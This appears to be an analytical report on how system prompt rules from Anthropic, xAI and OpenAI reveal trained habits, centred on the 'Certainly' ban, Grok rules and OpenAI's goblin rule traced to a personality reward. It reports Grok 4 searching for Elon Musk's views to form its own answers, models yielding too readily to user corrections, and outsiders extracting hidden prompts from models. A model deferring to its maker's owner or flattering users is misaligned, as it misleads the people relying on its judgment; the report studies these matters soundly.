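# What system prompt rules reveal about the trained quirks of AI models

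## What is a system prompt, and why read its rules as evidence about training?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to instruct an AI model. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, the model receives the developer's text first, then the question, and answers based on both. Most users never see the system prompt, which can be long. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 system prompts from 62 companies and found that those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words.

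System prompts take precedence over what the user writes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives an example in which a developer forbids copyrighted content, so the model declines a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also calls a system prompt a "developer prompt" or "base instructions".

### Prompts and weights

The model itself consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and a prompt cannot change them. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word across a huge collection of text, and the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). A model at this stage only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that it does not follow instructions, so it may respond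 to a question with more questions.

Post-training turns that model into an assistant, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and adjust the weights until the model gives answers like them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a reward model, a second model trained on people's rankings of answers to predict which ones they prefer.

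A small amount of post-training can greatly change how a model behaves. Türkoğlu reports that for the largest version of InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, the two methods together took less than 2% of the computation used in pre-training. Türkoğlu also reports that human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a plain model more than a hundred times its size.

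Reward signals can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a score meant to encourage a playful personality. In this report, a quirk is a recurrent behaviour that training produced and the developer did not intend.

A model's default behaviour is what it does when no instruction addresses the matter. Users of a chat app rarely see this behaviour on its own, because the system prompt is always there. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the claude.ai app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt. The weights were the same in both cases.

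Prompts are also quick to edit. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI changed the prompt of its assistant, Grok, on three dates between 9 and 15 July 2025, a pace no retraining schedule would allow. So when a developer discovers an unwelcome behaviour after training, an obvious and easy remedy is to add a corrective rule, a line written to reduce that behaviour.

### What a prompt contains

System prompts contain corrective rules alongside lines that serve other purposes. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a documentation page that includes the English prompt dated 9 November. The tool instruction comes from OpenAI's prompt for its coding agent, Codex (a model that runs commands and edits files as well as answering questions).

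| Kind of line | Example, in paraphrase | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Today's date, which the software fills in | Claude Opus 5 |
| Tool instruction | Always set the working directory when running a shell command | Codex |
| Policy | Write no malicious code, even for education | Claude Opus 5 |
| Style | Use a warm tone | Claude Opus 5 |
| Corrective rule | Avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Claude Opus 5 |

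Tool instructions take up most of the space in system prompts. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over their collection, and it assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety policy. The classifier is rough (it labeled 35 of 48 test passages correctly), but the gap is wide enough that tools and procedures would still be the largest category even with many errors. Anyone who reads prompts for signs of trained habits is therefore using only a small part of the text.

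That count had no separate category for corrective rules, and it is hard to see how it could, because a rule's wording often doesn't show why it was written. The Opus 5 prompt also instructs Claude not to curse unless the person asks for it or curses a lot. A developer might write that line because the model swore too much, or to settle the matter in advance for a model that never swore. The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" is easier to interpret, because the words are harmless and it would be odd to single them out without having seen too many of them. Anthropic adds in the same place that such words come across as disingenuous, which explains the objection but doesn't show how often the model used them.

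### How outsiders get hold of prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since August 2024. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely on his blog, recorded the first batch in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). xAI also keeps a public repository of Grok prompts, from which Neumann and colleagues took the July 2025 edits. Willison therefore slightly overstated the case in April 2026 when he called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

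The wording of Anthropic's published prompts is reliable because it comes from the developer, but the collection is incomplete. According to its index, *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version that some chats use when web search is off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic adds none of this text when programmers use Claude through the API.

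Willison found another gap in September 2026. The published prompt for the model Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model could describe detailed rules for using it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). Willison asked the model where the rules came from. According to its reply, the core prompt is followed by blocks for particular tools and features, such as memory, search and file creation, depending on what is switched on in the session. The collection also leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agents for programming and office work.

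A model's account of its own input is weak evidence on its own, but here leaked texts support it. Patsakis and colleagues paired five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Tool instructions made up 17% of the published text and 57% of the leaked text. A model may therefore be receiving a rule that is missing from Anthropic's pages.

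OpenAI's Codex is a second source of published prompts. OpenAI describes the command-line version of the agent as "fully open-source", and the public code includes the prompt files along with the notes that engineers write when they change them. These notes sometimes give the reason for a rule. In October 2025, for instance, an OpenAI engineer tightened an instruction about labelling blocks of code after reports that the model was leaving the label out. The model also receives text that isn't in the prompt files. A note from January 2026 shows OpenAI moving to a separate message about permissions, which the program assembles at the start of each session. The files are also written for a coding agent, so they are no guide to the prompt behind ChatGPT.

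For most other products, outsiders depend on prompts that were leaked, or extracted by getting the model to repeat them. Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 376 were leaked or reconstructed, and no one can check most of them against an original. A rare chance to check came when the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026. System Prompt Open (2026), a gallery of prompts that researchers extracted from 45 models and agents, reports that the extracted texts matched the source with 85–95% accuracy, though they missed some sections and embellished others. The researchers also found models producing fragments of other models' prompts. The results for the five Claude pairs are similar but more uneven. In four of them, the leaked file contained 76–94% of the official text, counted in runs of five words, and in the fifth it contained only 38%.

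An odd and specific rule that appears in several independent extractions is probably real. Its exact wording, capitalization and number of repetitions are less reliable, so extractions are weaker evidence of how forcefully the developer stated it. Histories pieced together from leaks are less reliable still. The official prompts for the Claude Sonnet models changed by about 1,300 words on average between releases, counting additions and deletions, while the figure for a leaked series of Claude prompts was about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the leaks, so a rule that seems to vanish from such a series may only have been missed in one extraction.

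### From a rule to a quirk

People have read system prompt rules as evidence of a model's quirks for about as long as the prompts have been published. In the 2024 post, Willison took a line forbidding Claude to open its replies with "Certainly!" as a clear hint of annoying behaviour that Anthropic had tried to correct. In May 2025, Willison (2025) made the argument more fully in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, comparing prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did the foolish thing they forbid. The post says that a system prompt can often, though not always, be read as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do" before the developer ruled them out.

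Drew Breunig, who also writes about prompts, treats many such lines as hot fixes, the software term for quick repairs to a product already in use. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), he guessed that the prompt banned "honestly" because the habit had been hard to train out or someone had reported it too late. Journalists reason the same way. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* presented OpenAI's rule as an apparent correction of a strong past habit.

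Srihari Sriraman goes further in nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (February 2026), which looks at coding agents whose developers repeat an instruction many times, or put it in capitals with words like MUST and NEVER. Breunig calls this "fighting the weights", meaning instructing a model against what its training inclines it to do. Sriraman writes that the struggle "proves that the model is biased in specific ways", and uses those biases to guess at the data and rewards behind them, labelling the guesses as conjectures. "Proves" is a strong word for the claim about bias, though, particularly as Sriraman had not yet measured one of the two habits that the article discusses.

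Reading prompts as evidence about training is appealing because they are in plain English, while developers disclose little about their training data or reward signals and nobody can identify a habit by looking at the weights. Patsakis and colleagues object to a related practice, treating leaked prompts as evidence of a company's hidden values, and argue that the texts are closer to configuration files. Their objection doesn't refute Willison's inference, since a configuration file can contain many corrections to a model's habits. But their study does give a reason for caution about the inference, because it analyses only text and leaves open whether differences between prompts change what the models do.

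Inferring a claim about training from a line in a prompt takes four steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A reader who is 90% confident of each step, given the earlier ones, should be only about 66% confident of the conclusion.

1. **The rule answers a behaviour that someone observed.** The Codex note about code labels is direct evidence of this, because the engineer mentions the reports. Most rules come with no such note, and a cautious developer can forbid something that no one has seen the model do.

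2. **The behaviour came from the model and not from its surroundings.** The surroundings include the rest of the prompt, the tools, and the program that runs the model. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may credit a model with behaviour that a hidden prompt caused, and developers could make the same mistake with their own long prompts. Claude 4's prompt supplied the result of the 2024 US election and then instructed Claude not to mention it unless it was relevant. Willison explains the second line by a general tendency of models to talk about whatever is in their prompts. Without the first line, Anthropic would hardly have needed the second.

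3. **The behaviour belongs to the model now in use.** When Willison compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the only differences were the model information at the top and one full stop. Every corrective rule in the text therefore applied to two models at once. Any of them might have answered a habit of only one, or of an older model that both had replaced.

4. **Training produced the behaviour.** In a loose sense training produces everything a model does. The claim here is narrower: some pattern in the examples or the rewards made this behaviour recur. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a few strange answers can turn up without any lasting inclination behind them, and a few complaints may be enough to get a rule written. A developer might also have trained a behaviour on purpose, such as answering in lists, and then forbidden it in one product where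 it was out of place. That would be a trained habit, but not a quirk.

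## Why do developers say they write corrective rules?

Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic who works on Claude's character and has written parts of its prompts, has given the most detailed first-hand account of why system prompts contain the rules they do. Her explanations concern Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, models from 2024 that are now several generations old. They are not evidence of any current model's habits, but they still show how a developer gets from an unwanted behaviour to a rule.

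Anthropic's official description is much vaguer. Anthropic writes in its current documentation that its prompts supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. In 2025 the example was putting code in Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text). Neither version mentions correcting a habit. Askell did mention it in March 2024, when she gave two reasons for having a system prompt. It gives the model live information such as the date, and it lets Anthropic "tweak behaviors until the next finetune" (the next round of post-training), which would make a corrective rule a temporary fix.

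### The Claude 3 prompt, line by line

Askell posted the Claude 3 prompt on Twitter and explained it piece by piece. Willison (2024) noted the thread on 7 March in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, and Carrigan reproduced the prompt with Askell's comments in *What makes Claude Claude?*. The prompt was only about 200 words long, short enough to compare nearly every line with the reason Askell gave and with what an outsider might have guessed.

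| Line, in paraphrase | An outsider's likely guess | Askell's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's name, its maker, the date, when its knowledge ends | The model needs these facts | The same |
| Answer very simple questions concisely | Claude rambled | The same |
| Help express widely held views even if Claude disagrees, then discuss broader perspectives | Claude refused to write things it disagreed with | Claude refused right-wing tasks a bit more often than left-wing ones |
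| Don't stereotype, including majority groups | Claude stereotyped majority groups | Claude was less likely to recognise harmful stereotypes of majority groups |
| On controversial topics, don't play down harmful content or imply that both sides are reasonable | Training made Claude too even-handed | The line about widely held views could make Claude too even-handed |
| Don't mention this information unless it is relevant | Anthropic wanted to keep the prompt secret | Claude would bring up its prompt at every opportunity |

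Askell treated the remaining line, about being happy to help and using Markdown for code, as self-explanatory.

The clearest mistake was to suspect that the line was meant to keep the prompt secret. Askell wrote that Anthropic knew the prompt was trivial to extract, so hiding it would have been pointless. Willison's warning-sign argument explains the line better than a corporate motive does, because the line did forbid something that Claude had been doing. But the behaviour depended on the prompt as well as on the model, since Claude could only talk about its system prompt when it had one.

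At the time, The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* suggested that a single line in the system prompt could cause the model to fake self-awareness more than its rivals, but none of the reasons in Askell's thread concerned self-awareness.

The line about widely held views mentions neither left nor right, so a reader could work out that Claude had been refusing some political tasks but not which ones. Askell compared only left-wing and right-wing views inside the "Overton window", the range of opinion that the public treats as acceptable. She described the difference as small and gave no figures.

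Askell returned to this line in a November 2024 podcast interview, published in Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Her example was a model that refuses a request about a right-wing politician but accepts the equivalent request about a left-wing one. The rule refers to the number of people who hold a view because Anthropic didn't want Claude to treat a request as harmful merely because its own opinion differed. Earlier in the interview, Askell described a model that picks up a political leaning from human preference data during training. She meant this as an illustration, not a diagnosis of Claude 3, but if something like it happened, the refusals were a trained quirk.

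Anthropic added the line about controversial topics, by contrast, to correct a side effect of another line in the prompt. That other line told Claude to help with widely held views and then discuss broader perspectives. With it, Claude could become "a bit more 'both sides'" on issues outside the Overton window, where Anthropic did not want it to imply that each side had a reasonable case. A reader who took the ban on false balance as evidence about training would have been wrong, or at best half right, since "a bit more" means Claude may already have had some of this tendency. Programmers who used Claude 3 through the API received neither line, so they had no reason to see the side effect.

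In the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told Claude to present information on controversial topics "without claiming to be presenting objective facts". Fridman took this as a considered position that what matters is how many people believe something, not what Claude thinks is objectively true. But Askell said she had been trying to make Claude more open and neutral, and in early versions of the prompt it responded by talking about how objective it was. She thought a model that still had biases should not announce its objectivity, so she told it to stop. The change from "objective information" in the Claude 3 prompt to "clear information" in the later one fits her explanation, although she did not say which wording had caused the habit.

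Anthropic gave the political lines about controversial views and stereotypes to Claude 3 Opus but not to Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and faster model in the same family. Perhaps Haiku treated left and right alike, or perhaps Anthropic wanted to keep a fast model's prompt short. We can't tell which from the prompts alone, so a missing rule is poor evidence that a model lacks the habit it would correct.

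### The ban on "Certainly"

The rule against opening a reply with "Certainly" has the most complete history of any that Askell has explained. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt dated 12 July 2024, Anthropic told Claude to leave out filler phrases, including "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!", and specifically told it not to start a response with "Certainly" in any way. The prompts for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku have no such line, so this rule, unlike many, pointed to one particular model.

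When Fridman asked why the line had since disappeared, Askell explained that the model had picked up a habit during training of starting almost everything with "Certainly". If she ruled out only that word, the model would switch to another affirmation, so she listed the alternatives too. She had also found that naming the exact phrase helped break the habit, though she did not claim to know why. Anthropic then improved the training so that the behaviour largely stopped, and Askell could remove the line.

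Willison was therefore right when he guessed in August 2024 that the line hinted at annoying behaviour. Askell described one habit and a set of substitutes for it, so the five forbidden openings don't necessarily reflect five separate habits. The model may have rarely opened with "Absolutely!" until someone banned "Certainly!".

The dates support her account. The rule was still in the prompt of 9 September 2024 but was gone by 22 October, when Anthropic released a retrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a new prompt. Anthropic was evidently not cutting lines to save space, since the published text grew from 10,888 to 24,884 characters between those two versions, according to LLMastery's *Sonnet 3.5 Refresh Benchmark* (2024). Askell said only that Claude used affirmations "a bit less" as a result.

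The October prompt also contained a new rule built the same way. Anthropic listed ten phrases, including "I aim to be direct" and "I need to be honest", and wrote that Claude "NEVER" makes such remarks about its own directness or honesty. Fridman did not ask about this rule. The history of "Certainly" suggests that a newer model had picked up a new verbal habit, and the ten near-identical phrases look as though someone copied them from real answers. But Anthropic put the same rule in the prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, released at the same time, so the text doesn't show whether one model had the habit or both did.

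Askell's testimony about "Certainly" covers all four steps from the rule to the quirk. But she did not say which examples or rewards had taught Claude to talk this way, and nobody could have worked that out from the rule.

She did compare prompting with more training, calling the prompt the "less robust but faster" way of solving problems. A developer can later generate examples of the behaviour that the prompt brings about and train the model on them, after which the prompt line is no longer necessary.

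### Writing the tests before the prompt

In December 2024 Askell described a general procedure for writing system prompts, which Willison quoted in full. She borrowed it from test-driven development, in which programmers write a program's tests before the program itself. The developer first collects messages to which the model responds badly, "where the default behavior isn't what you want", and then looks for a prompt that makes the model respond well to them. After that, the developer looks for messages where the model misapplies the new prompt, fixes the prompt, adds more test messages and repeats the process.

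Suppose a developer used this procedure to stop Claude from opening responses with "Certainly!" The first test set would be questions that Claude answers that way when it has no instructions. The developer adds a rule against the word, finds that Claude now opens with "Absolutely!", and adds that word to the rule. If Claude then refuses to use the word "certainly" in a story, the developer limits the rule to the start of a response and adds the story request to the test set.

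If a developer works like this, we can much more safely infer a behaviour from a rule. The developer writes the rule after seeing the model under test fail, so the rule at least began as a description of that model. A developer who banned something no model had ever done, just to be cautious, would be breaking the procedure, because there would be no failing message to start from.

A rule written this way doesn't always reveal a quirk in the current model. A model can fail a test because of something its developer trained on purpose, which is not a quirk. The repair stage will also produce lines that correct the prompt rather than the model, such as the one against false balance. And the procedure doesn't require developers to delete a line when a new model no longer needs it. Askell was also giving advice on how to write good prompts, which is weaker evidence than a record of how Anthropic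 wrote each line of its own.

In the interview, Askell said the failing messages come from her own and her colleagues' conversations with Claude, user feedback, and online complaints. She was wary of the complaints because a problem that affects nearly every user might never come up online, and because people had insisted that Claude was getting worse when, in the cases she looked into, Anthropic had changed neither the model nor the prompt.

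Askell attributed these complaints to luck. Because a model's answers vary, the same request may succeed only half the time. A quarter of the people who try it twice would then see it work and then fail, which is enough to start a rumour that the model has got worse. She suggested running the request four or ten times before drawing a conclusion. A rule based on a test set is therefore better evidence of a lasting habit than one written after a burst of complaints, but the two look the same in the prompt.

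Some complaints did follow a real change, but in the system prompt rather than the weights. The prompt changed when Anthropic switched on a feature called artifacts for everyone, and Askell thought this shifted Claude's behaviour slightly. She advised people who preferred the old Claude to switch the feature off and see whether the problem went away, which is a simple way to test whether a behaviour comes from the model or from its prompt.

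### Why "NEVER" is a poor measure of severity

Capital letters and words like "never" make a rule look like a response to a serious problem. Askell told Fridman that she sometimes writes "NEVER" in capitals for its effect on the model, and only afterwards remembers that the public will read it too.

The strong wording is meant to make Claude say "Sure" less often. She did not mind if it happened now and then, but she wanted it in perhaps a couple of percent of responses rather than 20% or 30%, and a rule that sounds absolute gets closer to that than a mild one. She gave these figures as rough illustrations. She made a similar point about the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, where the model ranks its own answers by how well they fit a principle. She suggested that a plain "don't" might achieve the desired result 40% of the time and "never ever" 80%. The stronger version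 is meant to push the model far enough from where it started, but readers who see it think it is what Anthropic literally wants.

So a capitalised rule doesn't show how often the model misbehaved, let alone how much harm it did. A habit that appears in a quarter of answers could get a "NEVER", and so could one that appears in nearly all of them. Sriraman's view in the nilenso article, that emphasis is a sign of struggle, still has some merit, because nobody would need capitals if mild wording always worked. Askell's remarks support that much. But some of the emphasis is just how she writes, and a reader can't tell which capitals reflect a struggle and which reflect her style.

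The "Certainly" rule shows the risk of ranking habits by the tone of the rules against them. Askell recalled its wording as "never, ever, ever", but the published text only has Claude avoiding the word, without "never" or capitals. Ranked by tone, saying "Certainly", the best-documented verbal habit of 2024, would fall below the habit targeted by the later rule about being direct.

Developers may also word a rule mildly because they fear causing the opposite mistake. Askell disliked how often Claude apologised, but she expected that pushing hard against it would sometimes make the model rude, and she thought an undeserved insult much worse than an unnecessary apology. The 2024 prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered apologies only for cases where Claude declined a task. Askell also thought the models gave way "probably a little bit too much" when users corrected them, but that a model that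 wrongly insisted on its own answer would be even more annoying. The prompt Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 doesn't mention this habit, but the Claude 4 prompt includes an instruction to think a correction through before accepting it, since users make mistakes too. So Anthropic knew about the habit months before outsiders could read about it in a prompt.

### What xAI said about two Grok rules

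xAI explained two of its rules in July 2025, after its new model Grok 4 had embarrassed the company in public. Willison (2025) recorded both the explanation and the changes to the prompt. One new line told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Anyone who saw only that line could reasonably have suspected that xAI had trained the model to defer to Musk, who owned the company.

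xAI described something less direct. When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, and so it searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. Willison had already proposed much the same explanation from outside. As The Decoder reported, he thought Grok was drawing a conclusion from what it knew about its maker, and the phrasing of the question made a difference. If the user asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model gave a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

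The rule was good evidence that the behaviour had occurred, but it revealed little about the cause. Even xAI's account leaves the role of training unclear. Training presumably gave Grok its knowledge of who made it and its style of reasoning, but it may not have included any example or reward that favoured Musk's opinions. xAI also had an obvious interest in an explanation that involved no decision by its staff, and it had not released a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests. One part of its response suggests that the prompt was not the whole remedy. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company said it wanted to fix Grok 4 because consulting Musk's views was wrong for a truth-seeking AI.

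The other rule dealt with what Grok did when asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". This failure required an inclination to look itself up, a search tool, and the meme being online, and only the inclination could be a product of training. xAI accordingly told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid looking for them on X or the web. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because someone had found that a direct request to search brought the problem back.

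## What did OpenAI's rule against goblins reveal, and what did it leave hidden?

OpenAI's rule against goblins is the best documented corrective rule so far, because outsiders have the rule, OpenAI's account of where the habit came from, and a command for running the model without the rule.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Five days later, people reading Codex's public files were sharing an instruction that seemed unrelated to programming, and Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog. The instruction barred the model from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

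The goblin rule appeared twice in GPT-5.5's base instructions. Gizmodo showed that one copy followed a line about matching the tone of the final answer to the model's personality, and the other followed a ban on platitudes such as "I will do X, not Y". Entries for earlier models in the same file did not include the rule. The natural conclusion, that GPT-5.5 had a new problem with creatures, was only partly right.

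### What readers guessed

Gizmodo considered whether the creatures' names might be canary words, which developers plant in a prompt to detect attempts to hijack the model, but thought canary words would be more random. Other people suspected a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did enjoy the attention. According to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026), the ChatGPT account on X put the rule in its profile, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about "extra goblins" in GPT-6. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, denied that the rule was a marketing gimmick.

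*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a post written the day after the rule went viral, collected several people's guesses about how training caused the habit. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that models trying too hard to write well become fixated on one or two tricks. A couple of the people rating answers might have loved goblin imagery, and training might then have amplified that preference. Andy Ayrey thought the habit came from heavy training on programming problems, because good engineers call baffling faults "cursed". Another theory was that goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

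A commenter on the same post suggested a more mundane explanation. Engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, and the model may have used the word a few times in that sense. Someone at OpenAI who didn't know the expression might have found it bizarre and banned a range of similar creatures to be safe. If so, the model had no quirk, and the rule was an overreaction to a few reports.

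The rule's wording was not enough to tell which of these guesses was right, but other evidence narrowed them down. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted a search of his chat logs with agents that ran GPT-5.5 in a different program, OpenClaw. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a single day, apparently the way a person might say "thingy". Pash replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, posted a chart of how often successive GPT models used words like "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll", and noted that it had not told the models to avoid them.

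The Codex prompt described the model as "playful" and as having "a vivid inner life", which could have encouraged it to talk about goblins. But GPT-5.5 also talked about goblins in OpenClaw and on Arena, without the Codex prompt, so that prompt could not be the whole cause.

### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI explained the rule on 29 April. Its staff had first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. The staff were checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, which it says did not look especially alarming at the time. Both words could still have been rare after these increases.

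GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Its system prompt asked for a wise, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who would undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5).

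The gap did not yet prove a fault in training. The Nerdy prompt asked for quirkiness, though the part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also bring up fantasy more often than others do.

OpenAI therefore looked at the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, so staff could use Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Users' tastes can't explain this, because both sets of answers responded to the same tasks.

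OpenAI didn't say how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can add up. Each round of training makes the model mention goblins more often, so the next round has more mentions to reinforce.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. Staff tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might have doubled from 4% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.1% without it. The habit could therefore grow without the prompt while remaining far more common with it.

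OpenAI thinks that later training spread the habit. Developers can reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, a model fine-tuned on them becomes more inclined to mention goblins under any prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

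The rule names exactly these six creatures, and the model already had a separate tic for each one. A reader could not have known this from the wording. The commenter who thought most of the list was there as a precaution had made a reasonable guess, since Askell had lengthened the rule against "Certainly" for a similar reason.

### Why GPT-5.5 still needed the rule

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less as a result. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words.

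These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Retiring the personality had removed the prompt that most encouraged the habit, but the new model had the habit in its weights. OpenAI employees noticed it as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added the rule to reduce it. The rule was a temporary fix of the kind Askell had described for Claude.

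### Running Codex without the rule

OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free". Codex keeps a file on the user's computer that contains the base instructions for each model. The command works in three steps:

1. It copies the instructions for GPT-5.5 out of that file.
2. It deletes every line that contains the word "goblins" and saves the rest as a new file.
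3. It starts Codex with the new file in place of the normal instructions.

Each copy of the rule is on its own line, so the command removes both and leaves the other rules alone. Anyone with Codex can then easily run the same tasks with and without the rule and count how often the model mentions creatures. OpenAI published no such count, so we don't know how well the rule works.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* is the closest thing to an outside test. It describes about an hour spent trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins through the API. It asked each question ten times with no system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt, which included the rule. GPT-5.5 showed little sign of a preference for goblins. When asked for a creature beginning with G, it answered "giraffe" all 20 times. It never chose "goblin" as its favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", whereas GPT-5.2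 chose it eight times out of ten with no system prompt. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

The author took these results as evidence that human-feedback training hadn't caused the habit, because a habit learned that way should have appeared in the answers. The author thought it more likely that the model had a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI's explanation soon showed that a reward had caused the habit after all, although the author was partly right about personas.

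The test probably missed the habit because it used the wrong kind of question. GPT-5.5 tended to use creatures as metaphors while explaining something else, and a model can do that often without naming a goblin as its favourite word. A commenter who had told GPT-5.5 to use a wry sense of humour saw the habit in an ordinary conversation. After the commenter said they liked one mention of goblins, "goblins and tiny hats" appeared every other turn.

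The test also couldn't have isolated the effect of the rule, since the author switched the entire Codex prompt on and off. GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. It's hard to see why a ban on mentioning goblins would cause that change, so some other part of the prompt may have caused it.

### How much the rule gave away

The rule revealed the behaviour in unusual detail. From the text alone, a reader could infer that someone at OpenAI had seen GPT-5.5 bring up creatures where they didn't belong, and could tell which creatures. Willison reads prompts as lists of things a model used to do, and that approach worked well here.

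The rule was less useful for showing which models had the habit. Its absence from the Codex entries for earlier models suggested that the problem was new in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had measured a rise in mentions of goblins in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1 and a larger one with GPT-5.4. Perhaps the earlier models rarely mentioned goblins while programming, or nobody had complained enough for OpenAI to write a rule.

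The rule did not reveal the cause of the habit, which was a reward for a personality that OpenAI had retired before it released GPT-5.5. A reader could not have found that cause by studying GPT-5.5's own instructions. The rule also did not show that the model had learned the habit mainly under one prompt and carried it over to others.

Alexander came closest when he guessed that training had rewarded a stylistic trick too much. A commenter later declared him right, and he mostly was. OpenAI did find such a reward, but it doesn't mention raters who loved goblins. Alexander's guess also relied on general knowledge of how training goes wrong, and it would have fitted a ban on almost any odd metaphor.

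### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year, which would date it to the spring of 2025 or earlier. OpenAI doesn't say when it began training with the Nerdy reward, so the reward may have started the habit or only strengthened an existing one. It also doesn't explain why a reward for playful language favoured goblins in particular.

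The claim that the habit spread from Nerdy training is also less certain than the finding about the reward. Mentions with the Nerdy prompt and mentions without it rose together, as would happen if the habit were spreading, but another part of training could have raised both. The most direct check would be to train the same model again without the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

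In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread in two small open models. They collected answers that all mentioned goblins, trained a model on them under a single system prompt, and counted goblins under other prompts. Habits learned under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. After this training, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39% under various others, including OpenAI's rule. When the researchers instead trained with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, and the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

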